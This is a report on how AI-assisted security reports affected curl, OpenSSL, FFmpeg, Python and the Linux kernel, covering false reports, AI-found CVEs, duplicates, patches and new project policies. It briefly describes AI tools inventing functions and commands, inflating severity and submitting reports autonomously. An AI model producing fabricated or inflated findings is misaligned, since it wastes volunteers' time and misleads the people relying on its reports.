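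Only 11% of the 45 vulnerability claims were valid, below curl's 2026 average, partly because of the stricter standard for Low flaws. But 41 of them identified something that needed fixing. When Stenberg wrote about the scan in mid-November, eleven of the bugs were still pending, and the team had not looked at another 23 ordinary bugs from the same e-mail. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

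## Complaints from other projects: Python, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel

Maintainers of other projects were complaining about AI-assisted reports before curl ended its bounty, sometimes for different reasons. People who handle reports for Python projects objected to false ones, as Stenberg did. FFmpeg's volunteers objected to accurate reports that came with a deadline and no fix. The Linux kernel's developers found that even a correct report could take too long to read.

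### False reports to Python projects

Seth Larson triages security reports for CPython, the standard version of the Python language, and for the Python tools pip, urllib3 and Requests, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). Larson's *Slop security reports for open source* (2024), published five months before the HTTP/3 report reached curl, described a "concerning trend" of worthless security reports that looked legitimate at first glance, so maintainers had to spend time refuting them. Larson thought that maintainers should treat such reports as malicious, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*. That advice fits the harm the reports do better than the senders' motives, since Stenberg believed that many of the people who sent them to curl meant to help.

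Larson was describing what he had noticed himself, and he did not blame AI for all of it. He also mentioned spurious results from scanning tools and reporters who did not think critically.

A trend like this is hard for any one maintainer to see. The reports are spread over many projects, and maintainers usually cannot discuss confidential reports with outsiders, a problem Larson raised in TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports*. Someone who triages for several projects can notice the trend more easily.

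Similar complaints came from outside Python, probably around the middle of 2025. A Linux kernel developer posting as brauner wrote that the kernel's security address was getting strange reports that described normal behaviour as a vulnerability. Someone replied that systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines, had received at least four AI-written reports through its bug bounty in two weeks. Some of the instructions for triggering the supposed flaws used commands that do not exist, much like the invented function in curl's HTTP/3 report.

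### FFmpeg and the 1995 video game

FFmpeg is free software for encoding and decoding video and audio. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player use it, and volunteers write nearly all of its code.

In August 2025, the FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer told the project's mailing list that a steady stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late. Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. He added that FFmpeg was now getting "fully AI" generated reports from Big Sleep on top of this backlog.

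Big Sleep is an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Early that August, Google announced that Big Sleep had found about 20 flaws in several open-source projects, including FFmpeg. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most of the FFmpeg flaws were of low or medium severity, and Google did not supply patches.

The reports came with Project Zero's deadline, which gives a project 90 days to fix a flaw. If the project releases a fix in that time, Google publishes the details 30 days after the release. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline. On 29 July 2025 Google began a trial, which Willis (2025) explained on Project Zero's blog, of announcing each report about a week after sending it. The announcement would name the project that received the report, the affected product and the date the 90 days would end.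 The trial included Big Sleep's reports.

The early notice contains no technical details, and the 90-day deadline was years old, but some coverage made the rules sound worse than they were. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, wrote that researchers had to disclose vulnerabilities publicly within a week of discovery. Willis wanted to warn companies that build other people's code into their own products, because they are often slow to adopt fixes. FFmpeg is a good example of this problem because so many products include it.

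The dispute became public at the end of October, after Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format. The code handled the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers patched the bug but called the report "CVE slop" (Rudra, 2025, *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*). On X, the project asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to search "people's hobby code" with AI and expect volunteers to fix the bugs.

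At FFmpeg, "slop" meant something different than it did at curl. The bug was real, and FFmpeg fixed it. But the developers complained that the bug hardly mattered and that Google, which uses FFmpeg and employs many engineers, had left the work to them.

FFmpeg's maintainers had a stronger argument about the extra work than about the game's obscurity. An attacker chooses which file to send, so a flaw in an obscure decoder can endanger people who have never heard of *Rebel Assault II* if their program still includes that decoder. Google's defenders also pointed out that Google had not created the flaw, and that attackers with similar AI tools might soon find it. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public even if it gives maintainers more work for a while.

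FFmpeg's supporters answered that this kind of pressure drives volunteers away, which also makes software less safe. One example was Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library for reading structured documents. Earlier in 2025, he complained of spending unpaid hours on security reports, with Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers", and he later stepped down. He objected to security reports in general, so AI had enlarged an existing dispute over unpaid work.

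### Google's defence and its later patches

Google does not seem to have replied to FFmpeg directly. Its general defence of deadlines is in an FAQ by Google Project Zero (2019), which the team updated on the day the trial began. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when to publish, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google argued that attackers often find the same flaws, so a deadline creates a suitable degree of urgency. By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch.

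Those figures show that most recipients can meet the deadline, but they do not separate companies from volunteers. Project Zero's two examples of improvement are both software vendors, one of which became 40% faster at responding over seven years. A company can assign more staff to meet a deadline, while a volunteer project can usually only ask the same people for more of their free time.

Still, some open-source projects fix flaws quickly. FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed four flaws in 2026, each within four days, according to *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of its reports. On 3 November 2026, the list showed six reports from that year past their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. FFmpeg's grievance therefore seems to be less about the risk that Google will publish an unfixed flaw than about the labour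 of fixing it.

Project Zero also wrote that it often suggests a patch and is always willing to help with one, which makes the missing patches harder to explain. Google was already moving towards supplying more patches before the dispute broke out. On 6 October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had begun sending open-source projects patches written by CodeMender, an AI system, and reviewed by human researchers.

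In March 2026 Google joined Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in pledging $12.5 million for open-source security. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the money should help maintainers get fixes to users as well as find flaws.

On 29 July 2026, Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and leaves the program's other functions intact. During the trial period, Google's engineers also review the patches. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ programs, and projects can opt out.

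This addresses much of FFmpeg's complaint about missing fixes for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, but not for those found by Big Sleep. Kilian and Ingram do not mention the dispute, so there is no direct evidence that it caused the change. Google has kept the 90-day deadline and Project Zero's early notices.

FFmpeg's reaction to Anthropic in April 2026 suggests how much patches matter to maintainers. Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, and it sent fixes. FFmpeg publicly thanked the company and stressed that it had sent "real patches", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). When someone asked why the project was not angry about sloppy AI contributions, it replied that the patches appeared "to be written by humans". PiunikaWeb attributes the fixes to the model, however, so it is unclear who wrote them. AISLE had also sent proposed fixes with its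 reports to OpenSSL.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge, however, that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that took more time to review than they were worth.

### The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said in a conversation quoted by Willison (2026) on 3 April that AI slop had been "kind of funny" and had not really worried the developers, but that the reports had suddenly become good about a month earlier. The reports sent to curl changed in much the same way in March.

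Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. On 26 April Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, proposed adding a section on AI to the kernel's instructions for reporting security bugs. Kroah-Hartman approved it the next day, writing "Nice addition!" In the proposed section, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) calls AI an efficient way to find bugs in rarely explored code, but says that maintainers are sometimes forced to ignore the reports because they are so poor or inaccurate. This is consistent with Kroah-Hartman's earlier remark if many reports described a real bug but buried it in pages of speculation.

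Tarreau made five demands of anyone who used AI to find a bug:

- Keep the report short, and begin with a clear summary that includes the affected files, the versions and the impact. Nobody should have to search several pages for them.
- Send plain text. AI systems tend to add Markdown, symbols that mark headings and bold type, which make an e-mail harder to search and get mangled when developers quote or forward it.
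- State only consequences that can be verified. An acceptable example is that a bug lets any user gain a particular administrator's privilege. A list of things an attacker might conceivably do is not acceptable.
- Include a reproducer, meaning a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, and test it thoroughly. If it does not work, the reporter should seriously doubt that the bug is real.
- Propose a fix and test it before sending the report. The fix should name the earlier change that introduced the bug.

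Anyone who disregards these points risks being ignored. The first three mainly save reading time, which matters even when the bug is real. In *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, Larson made the same complaint about reports that had more than five headings and were as long as a blog post. He wrote that maintainers needed more time than necessary to find out whether the flaw was genuine.

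The last two demands shift work back to the sender. A reporter who has run the reproducer and tested the fix has already done some of the checking that fell to curl's team. According to the kernel's instructions, a tested fix saves maintainers time even if it is the wrong one, because it helps them understand the bug.

Tarreau also asked reporters to use common sense about old code. If a file has a single maintainer and nobody has touched it for more than a year, it probably has almost no users left, and an unimportant bug there is not worth the maintainer's time. FFmpeg's developers would presumably have liked Google to apply that rule to the Smush decoder. But the rule is safer for a driver, which normally does nothing unless the machine contains the old hardware, than for a decoder that an attacker can reach by sending a file.

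The kernel project adopted the guidance in 19 days. Tarreau sent a second version on 3 May and a third on 9 May, and the project merged it on 15 May for Linux 7.1 (Larabel, 2026, *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*). Under a companion text, the private security list is only for urgent, easily exploited bugs, and reporters should check whether a bug "actually crosses a trust boundary" (quoted in Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*).

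Duplicate reports were another problem. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that the security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* also quotes him advising these people to read the documentation and write a patch.

The Linux kernel's current *Security bugs* instructions deal with duplicates by telling reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public. In the security team's experience, several researchers often find such a bug on the same day, so secrecy achieves little. Reporters should still keep the reproducer private until a maintainer asks for it. The kernel's policy goes further than curl's October 2026 rule, which made only minor flaws public.

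The Linux kernel project has also written instructions for AI systems. Its *AI Coding Assistants* says that writing a fix is "not optional" and that the assistant must report anything it could not build, test or reproduce. The assistant must never send a report itself, so a person has to review the result first. A careless sender may never read the rules, but an AI tool can read them if its user or maker points it to them. It is unknown how many users and makers do this, or how the rules have affected the number of bad reports.

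### Two to eight hours per report

In March 2026 Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), roughly estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Robinson estimated that each report took two to eight hours of work that maintainers had not planned for.

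At that rate, two or three reports a week would take 4 to 24 hours. Two hundred reports arriving together would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Robinson did not explain how he arrived at these figures, and Axios does not say whether the hours include writing a fix. They are plausible for an ordinary report, since Stenberg's figures for curl in 2025 come to 1.5 to 12 hours of combined time per report. But multiplying them by hundreds of reports probably gives too high a total, because maintainers can dismiss a duplicate quickly once they recognise it, and the kernel's developers ignore some bad reports.

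Reporters who cannot help with the flaws they report add to maintainers' work. Robinson said that many could not answer maintainers' questions, which suggested that AI had found the flaws or that AI agents were sending the reports on their own. Axios linked the increase to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that almost anyone can set up to search projects for bugs and submit what it finds.

At the time, this mostly affected the best-known projects, which tend to have more people to deal with it. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, told Axios that maintainers like him were "just praying" not to be next. In May, OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) listed invented findings and inflated severity scores among the risks of AI tools. By then, an OpenSSF working group was collecting advice and drafting model policies for projects that had none.

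## AISLE's own reports to curl

AISLE was reporting flaws to curl during the same months that low-quality AI-generated reports were exhausting curl's maintainers. This makes curl a good check on the praise from OpenSSL, because its maintainers received reports from the same company but had good reason to distrust AI. Stenberg also publishes far more about incoming reports than OpenSSL does.

### From HackerOne to private lists

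AISLE first used HackerOne under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater". On 23 September 2025, curl received a report from Fort, which its team confirmed as a real vulnerability. Three days later, Stenberg (2025) wrote in his weekly e-mail *Daniel's week* that curl had confirmed one of that week's four HackerOne reports, almost certainly Fort's, and rated it Low.

That October, Stenberg (2025) described what he saw as a new kind of tool in *A new breed of analyzers* and gave AISLE only part of the credit. On 11 August, curl had received its first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI, from Google's Big Sleep. Joshua Rogers followed in mid-September with findings from ZeroPath, and Fort reported after him.

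These analyzers read source code without building it first. curl has many optional parts, and an older tool that needs a build checks only the parts included in it. The new tools also compared the code with what it was supposed to do. One tool found that curl's telnet code sent a certain byte unchanged, although the telnet protocol treats that byte as the start of a command. This impressed Stenberg, but he called the tools an evolution and not a revolution, since curl fixes several hundred bugs per release anyway. He returned to the subject in his review of 2025, under the heading "AI improvements".

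By 10 October Fort had sent two lists with about twenty possible issues, while Rogers had sent around 400. A week later, Stenberg reported that the maintainers had reviewed all 809 issues from ZeroPath and AISLE and had fixed about 15% of them. That percentage is a poor measure of AISLE's accuracy, because most of the issues probably came from ZeroPath. It is also a poor measure of false positives, because the maintainers dismissed many issues as too minor.

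By Fort's own count in late January 2026, AISLE had five curl CVEs, including three of the six in curl 8.18.0, released that month. After its first reports through HackerOne, AISLE began contacting curl's security team directly and sent over 30 more issues. Fort also counted 24 curl pull requests that credit him as the reporter. If each pull request resolved a different one of the issues sent directly, curl acted on roughly 60 to 80% of those issues.

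Fort went further and called most of these findings valid security issues. Stenberg described what the new analyzers found more modestly, as mixed-up variables, small memory leaks in odd situations and similar slips. In its customer story about curl, AISLE adds the 24 pull requests to the five CVEs to get "29 valid findings". This total may count some flaws twice, because a pull request that fixes a CVE would normally credit the reporter too.

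The private channel let AISLE and curl avoid the worst problems with HackerOne. Stenberg said that curl received twelve reports on HackerOne in the week before Christmas and confirmed none, while good reports kept arriving, some of them by e-mail. He did not name the people who sent the good reports. curl does not offer the private channel to everyone, and by the summer of 2026 it refused to answer any e-mailed vulnerability reports, even from regular reporters, because they were hard to track and to publish afterwards. By then AISLE was using HackerOne again, at least for some reports.

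### Thirty CVEs in three releases

AISLE says that curl started using its analyzer in February 2026. The large numbers came later in the year:

| curl release | Date | CVEs published | Found by AISLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | 7 January 2026 | 6 | 3 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 6 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 | 6 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | 18 |

Including the two from 2025, AISLE counts 35 CVEs in curl, and Stenberg (2026) gives the same total in *A curl audit by Aisle*. AISLE had found about one in seven of the 239 vulnerabilities that curl had fixed in its history by October.

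The June batch included CVE-2026-8932, which dated from March 2001 and was the oldest flaw yet reported in curl. Some servers identify a user by a certificate stored on the user's machine. If a program switched to a different certificate, libcurl could keep using a connection opened with the old one, and so act under the wrong identity. Stenberg confirmed the flaw's age and AISLE's six findings.

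The October release had 24 fixes, up from the 22 pending in late September. AISLE (2026) says in a press release, *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs in Latest cURL Release*, that Stenberg had asked it for a comprehensive review. Stenberg does not mention a request in his post, but he calls the work curl's fifth external audit and put AISLE's report on curl's website, which is consistent with AISLE's account.

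In its headline that day, AISLE credited a single audit with 24 CVEs, 18 of them in the new release. The other six are presumably those from September. If so, the August reports were the first part of the same audit, although neither side says when Stenberg asked for the audit.

Anthropic, not AISLE, found the most serious flaw in the October release, the one rated High. Two days after the release, according to Stenberg, curl's team already had another five confirmed vulnerabilities to work on, so flaws remained in the code after the audit.

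### The 29 reports of August 2026

In August, curl received only seven reports in the first week after its summer break, and Stenberg was still happy with the low numbers a week later. On 24 August he posted that three CVEs were pending, that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl, and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system, and the next day Stenberg posted the result as "Mythos: 0, Aisle: 29".

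Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that six of the 29 became CVEs in time for the release on 2 September. All six were rated Low. Fort's count is consistent with the ten CVEs that curl published: three that were already pending, AISLE's six, and one in wcurl, a small companion tool.

Fort presents this as a six-to-zero win with an unusually clean baseline, because Stenberg had posted the zero before AISLE had any results. He is right about the timing, but the comparison was less clean because nobody equalized the effort behind the scans, and Mythos had already reported its earlier finding in May. Three weeks later, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the High-severity flaw.

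The 23 other reports matter more for judging the burden AISLE placed on curl's team. According to AISLE's customer story, the team ruled one a false positive and considered the other 22 valid, low-level bugs. That would be an excellent result if the account is accurate.

The customer story does not fit well with what Stenberg wrote on 5 September. The curl team had stopped assessing reports a few days before the release and was only then returning to an "extensive queue", most of it from AISLE. It already knew that some of these reports described real vulnerabilities. So either curl had not yet judged many of the 23, or AISLE had sent many more reports in the meantime. In the first case, some of the supposed low-level bugs probably became CVEs in October. The customer story also gets two other dates wrong, putting the end of curl's bounty in late 2025 instead of January 2026 and the Mythos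 scan in June instead of May.

Even the figure of 29 is uncertain. Stenberg posted it on 25 August, but according to Fort's dates, AISLE reported three of the six CVEs on 26 and 27 August. AISLE may have announced a list of 29 and then filed the reports one by one. If not, it made more than 29 reports that week, and the success rate of six in 29 (21%) is too high.

Neither curl nor AISLE has published a list of the 23 with a verdict on each, so anything further would be guesswork.

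None of the accounts mentions duplicate reports, though careful reporters file them too. In June, Stenberg privately reported a memory error to OpenSSL that curl's automated tests had triggered in the library. OpenSSL replied that the error was not a security problem and had already been reported by someone else, who worked at AISLE.

### What a good reporter costs

The middle estimate for curl in 2025 was 3.5 hours of work per report. At that rate, a rough estimate for the 29 reports is 100 hours of combined work, including about 80 for the 23 without a CVE. The reports arrived nine days before a release, and there were about four times as many as curl had received in the first week of August.

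The curl team confirmed six of AISLE's 29 reports as vulnerabilities. That rate was good but not exceptional, though it was higher than in two other efforts. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues, of which the team had confirmed one by the time Stenberg wrote about it. The team later confirmed five of 45 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, under a stricter standard for flaws rated Low.

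In September, AISLE made ordinary bugs less of a burden for curl by sending another 160 issues separately from its vulnerability reports, labelled as bugs only. Stenberg wrote that they were well explained, that many came with patches, and that most were genuine. The maintainers chose which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Had AISLE sent the same issues as security reports, somebody would have had to assess each one promptly in case it was dangerous, which could have stopped curl's security work for weeks.

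By September 2026, AISLE also employed Rogers, whose ZeroPath findings had impressed Stenberg in 2025. Rogers ranked fourth among curl's contributors in 2026 by number of changes.

In his October post, Stenberg wrote that curl had "nothing but positive experiences" working with AISLE, and that AISLE had found more CVEs in curl than any other group or individual. He credited the detailed, accurate findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them, so like Mráz and Caswell, he was praising the AI system and its operators together. His praise is stronger evidence than theirs in one respect, because he published it on his own blog, where he had also dismissed the excitement about Mythos as mostly marketing. But he is not disinterested, since curl uses AISLE's analyzer and AISLE advertises the fact.

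In October 2025 Stenberg called the new AI tools in general "a powerful tool that highlights code areas that need more attention". In the AISLE customer story used in that advertising, he says almost the same thing about AISLE alone. He may have reworded it for the company himself, but the second quotation is not good evidence of a separate judgement.

### Are AI-written patches any good?

At FOSDEM in February 2026, Stenberg praised AI tools for finding more than 100 bugs in curl but said the patches they propose are never good. Brockmeier quotes him as adding, "A human fixes code way better than the AIs do."

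OpenSSL had just accepted five fixes from AISLE. If AISLE's system wrote those patches, as Fort says, "never" was too strong. But the two projects may not disagree much. Most of the five were very short, and a maintainer can accept a patch that works and still think a person would have written a better one.

The evidence from curl later in the year is mixed. In *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl*, AISLE (2026) says that its platform generated the fixes for three of the six June flaws. Stenberg credited AISLE with the findings but did not comment on who or what wrote the fixes. In November he commented in more detail on the patches from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. He found some of them almost exactly right, which is a clear improvement on "never", but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

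He does want reporters to send patches. He tells them that even an imperfect patch helps the team understand the problem, and that getting 80% of the way is still valuable. The Linux kernel's developers ask for tested fixes for much the same reason. On this view, it makes sense for OpenSSL to use AISLE's proposals as a starting point, whatever the quality of the code.

In October Stenberg described a steep rise in pull requests made with AI. Their quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had produced. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

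## OpenSSL after January: more reporters and new rules

AISLE reported every flaw in OpenSSL's January advisory. By June, other people were reporting most of the flaws, and several of them often reported the same one. OpenSSL also changed its rules for contributed code and for security reports during 2026.

### Five security releases from April to December

OpenSSL described seven flaws in its April advisory (OpenSSL, 2026) and 18 in its June one (OpenSSL, 2026). Mráz's *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026) listed nine in August. The security blog of the Japanese company SIOS (2026) lists 14 for 29 September. The last release, on 1 December, fixed 16, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

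| Release | Flaws | High | Moderate | Low | AISLE among the finders | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 April | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 June | 18 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 25 August | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 29 September | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 | At least 1 | At least 5 |
| 1 December | 16 | 0 | 3 | 13 | None of the first 8 published | No figure |

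The September figures for finders come from OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, which covers 13 of the 14 flaws.

Other counts differ because OpenSSL sometimes publishes a low-severity flaw before the release that fixes it. Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (2026) includes one from March in its April total. OpenSSL had published 12 of the 16 December flaws by 24 November, so CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government notice about the December advisory, lists only four. By the table's counts, the five releases after January fixed 64 flaws, compared with the six flaws OpenSSL published in the first nine months of 2025.

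Other finders soon overtook AISLE, which was among the finders of eight flaws after January. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported seven of the June flaws, all on 16 and 17 April, and was the only person to report five of them. Thai Duong of the security firm Calif found the only June flaw rated High, with help from Claude and Anthropic's researchers. Trail of Bits, which had examined curl with OpenAI in June, was among the finders of nine flaws that OpenSSL published from August to November. Bhabani Sankar Das, for whom OpenSSL lists no employer, was among the finders of ten flaws between June and November.

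Most of OpenSSL's credits don't show whether the finder used AI. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may have helped Gaynor, but the advisory doesn't mention it. OpenSSL did write, when it announced its AI policy, that AI models had discovered many of the vulnerabilities it had recently fixed. It didn't name AISLE, but the evidence that AI was used to find the January vulnerabilities had come mostly from AISLE itself.

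AISLE's number of findings fell as well as its share, so competition explains only part of its decline. The company's last dated report in these advisories is from 30 March. Its system may have already found most of the flaws it could detect in OpenSSL, or the company may have turned to other projects. Its announcements from August and September include flaws in FFmpeg and Wireshark. AISLE's analyzer may also have caught new mistakes in pull requests, which would never appear in an advisory.

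The other reporters also brought some help. People from outside OpenSSL's two organisations wrote or helped to write eight of the 18 fixes in June. Red Hat staff worked on three of them, including two for flaws that only Gaynor had reported. The High flaw still took 43 days from report to release, one day less than January's and again over the one-month target.

### New flaws close to earlier fixes

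Several of the later flaws were in code that OpenSSL had recently repaired after a report from AISLE.

Mráz's January fix for CVE-2025-11187 made OpenSSL reject PKCS#12 files that specify too long a key, but it still allowed a one-byte key. Such a key has only 256 possible values, so an attacker who didn't know the password could forge a file with a 1 in 256 chance of being accepted. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported this flaw, which became CVE-2026-34181, on 2 March, 34 days after the January release, and Gaynor reported it in April.

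SM2, the Chinese signature algorithm, is a similar case. In September 2026, a year after fixing the timing leak that AISLE had found in SM2, OpenSSL fixed two more. One affected ARM and RISC-V processors, and the other affected all platforms. Abhinav Agarwal had reported the ARM and RISC-V leak on 2 May, 150 days before the release.

One of the four flaws OpenSSL announced on 24 November existed because a fix it made in September was incomplete, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件* (2026).

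None of this makes AISLE's reports bad, since a report can correctly describe one mistake without showing that the surrounding code is sound. But that limit is a good reason to want several independent finders, even though they produce duplicate reports.

### CVE-2026-28386: two reports 63 days apart

CVE-2026-28386 affected AES-CFB-128, an encryption mode that accepts data in pieces of any size. AES works on 16-byte blocks. If one piece left a block incomplete and the next was too short to complete it, OpenSSL's code for some recent x86 processors read up to 15 bytes past the end of the input. This could crash the program only if the input ended at the end of a memory page and the next page was unavailable. TLS doesn't use this mode, and only OpenSSL 3.6 had the flaw.

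Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported the vulnerability on 6 January and developed the fix. Gaynor reported it independently on 10 March, 28 days before the release.

Fort presents this as evidence for his view that the system built around AI models matters more than the models. He points out that AISLE reported the flaw two months before a company with the most capable model in the world. He also warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from one case. That warning is well founded, because the dates show only when each side reported the flaw, not when it started looking or how much effort it put in. AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025.

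The June advisory is evidence in the other direction. One of Gaynor's findings, CVE-2026-45445, was a Moderate flaw in OCB, the encryption method in which AISLE had found a Low flaw in December. When called through one interface, OpenSSL ignored the value meant to make each encryption different, so every message under the same key started from the same state. AISLE had evidently looked at OCB and either missed this flaw or didn't report it.

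The second report was partly a result of the delay. If the January release had included the fix, Gaynor would presumably not have found the flaw in March.

### CVE-2026-28389: six reports of one missing check

An encrypted CMS message names the algorithm that protects the key for each recipient. It can also include parameters for that algorithm, but they are optional. For one type of recipient, OpenSSL used the parameters without checking that they were there. If an attacker left them out, the program crashed before verifying anything about the message. The flaw was in every version that OpenSSL still supported.

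Six individuals or teams reported it before the April release:

| Date | Reporter | Days before release | Also reported CVE-2026-28390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Nathan Sportsman, Praetorian | 53 | No |
| 25 February | Daniel Rhea | 41 | No |
| 15 March | Jaeho Nam, Seoul National University | 23 | No |
| 26 March | Muhammad Daffa | 12 | Yes |
| 27 March | Three researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab | 11 | Yes |
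| 30 March | Joshua Rogers, AISLE | 8 | Yes |

CVE-2026-28390 was the same mistake in the code for another type of recipient. Chanho Kim reported that one too, on 31 March.

AISLE was the last of the six to report CVE-2026-28389 and the third of four to report CVE-2026-28390. Fort includes both in his total of 20 zero-days. He mentions that others reported them independently, but not that they did so first. OpenSSL already knew about both flaws when Rogers wrote, one of them for 45 days, so neither was a zero-day as AISLE uses the term. Without them, AISLE's total is 18, including three of the seven April flaws instead of five.

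Rogers may still have found both flaws independently, since the earlier reports were private. A late report can show that a system works, but it gives the maintainers no information they need.

The same kind of mistake turned up again in June. CVE-2026-42766 was a missing check for another optional field in CMS, this time in messages encrypted with a password. The first report arrived on 20 April, 13 days after OpenSSL published the April fixes, and three more followed by 18 May. The finders may have read the April fixes and looked for similar code, as Bob Beck of OpenSSL had apparently done in January.

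### What duplicates cost the maintainers

In January OpenSSL recorded one duplicate report for twelve flaws. The advisories from April, June and August record 60 reports of 34 flaws, so 26 were duplicates, and these duplicates concerned 13 of the flaws.

A duplicate report needs no new fix, but the maintainers first have to recognise it as a duplicate. A report that a malformed message crashes CMS decryption could have described CVE-2026-28389, CVE-2026-28390 or CVE-2026-42766. Somebody had to trace the crash to the line that caused it to tell which flaw it was, or whether it was new. The maintainers then have to answer the reporter and add their name and the date to the advisory.

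OpenSSL hasn't published how many hours it spends on duplicate reports. Christopher Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report would put the 26 duplicates at 52 to 208 hours. That is probably too high, since a maintainer can stop once the cause is clear. Even 208 hours would be manageable over the six months in which the duplicates arrived. But the advisories include only duplicates of flaws that received a CVE. The memory error that Stenberg reported to OpenSSL in June was a duplicate of a bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and nobody outside the project can count duplicates of that kind.

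Duplicates also make an embargo harder to keep. By 30 March, eight named people outside OpenSSL knew about CVE-2026-28389, not counting any vendors that had received the patches early. OpenSSL can ask reporters to wait but can't make them. Its security policy notes that researchers and intermediaries may have their own rules about whom they notify in advance.

On the other hand, six finders reported the same bug within 45 days, which supports the Linux kernel developers' view that keeping such bugs private achieves little.

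Later reports can also add information. CVE-2026-34182, which four people reported between 12 March and 28 May, covers two attacks on AuthEnvelopedData, the CMS container involved in January's High-severity flaw. In one, the attacker replaces the cipher with one that doesn't detect tampering. In the other, the attacker shortens the tamper-detection value to one byte, which is easy to guess. OpenSSL doesn't say who reported which attack, so some of the later reports may have described an attack that the first one didn't.

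### The AI policy for contributed code

In June OpenSSL adopted rules for people who use AI to write a substantial part of a contribution. They must declare the AI use in the commit message, on a line that begins "Assisted-by". They must also sign a new version of the contributor licence agreement, the contract that allows OpenSSL to use other people's code. Those who have signed the old agreement and don't use AI can carry on as before.

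OpenSSL's main reason was legal. The old agreement was written for contributors who were the author of their code, owned the rights to it and could guarantee that it was original. In most countries, copyright protects only work by a human author, so a contributor may have no copyright in AI-generated code to license. Under the new agreement, OpenSSL accepts such code without requiring the contributor to claim ownership of it. The contributor must also state that, as far as they know, the code doesn't infringe anyone else's rights, because an AI model may reproduce code from its training data.

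OpenSSL also said it acted when it did because AI tools had improved dramatically in about a year, its own engineers had experimented with them for tedious tasks, and it had seen more pull requests that seemed to involve AI. It didn't complain about the quality of those pull requests.

One clause, which requires contributors to confirm that they have "reviewed and understood" the AI's output, could still reduce the maintainers' work. A reviewer who asks about a strange line of code can then expect an answer. Stenberg suspected that some people who sent AI-written changes to curl couldn't have answered such questions. But the clause depends on contributors' honesty, and curl's experience with a similar question on its report form was discouraging.

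The policy covers code and documentation, not vulnerability reports, so a reporter may use AI to find and describe a flaw without saying so. The policy does apply to a patch sent with the report if OpenSSL adopts it. If the rule had existed in January, the fixes that AISLE says its system wrote should have carried an "Assisted-by" line. From June on, these lines could give outsiders some evidence, beyond a company's own blog, of AI's part in a fix.

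### The security policy of June

On 17 June, eight days after the release with 18 flaws, Mráz recorded six changes to the security policy in a note titled *Address some of the issues with the security policy*. He gave no other reason for the changes in the note and didn't mention AI.

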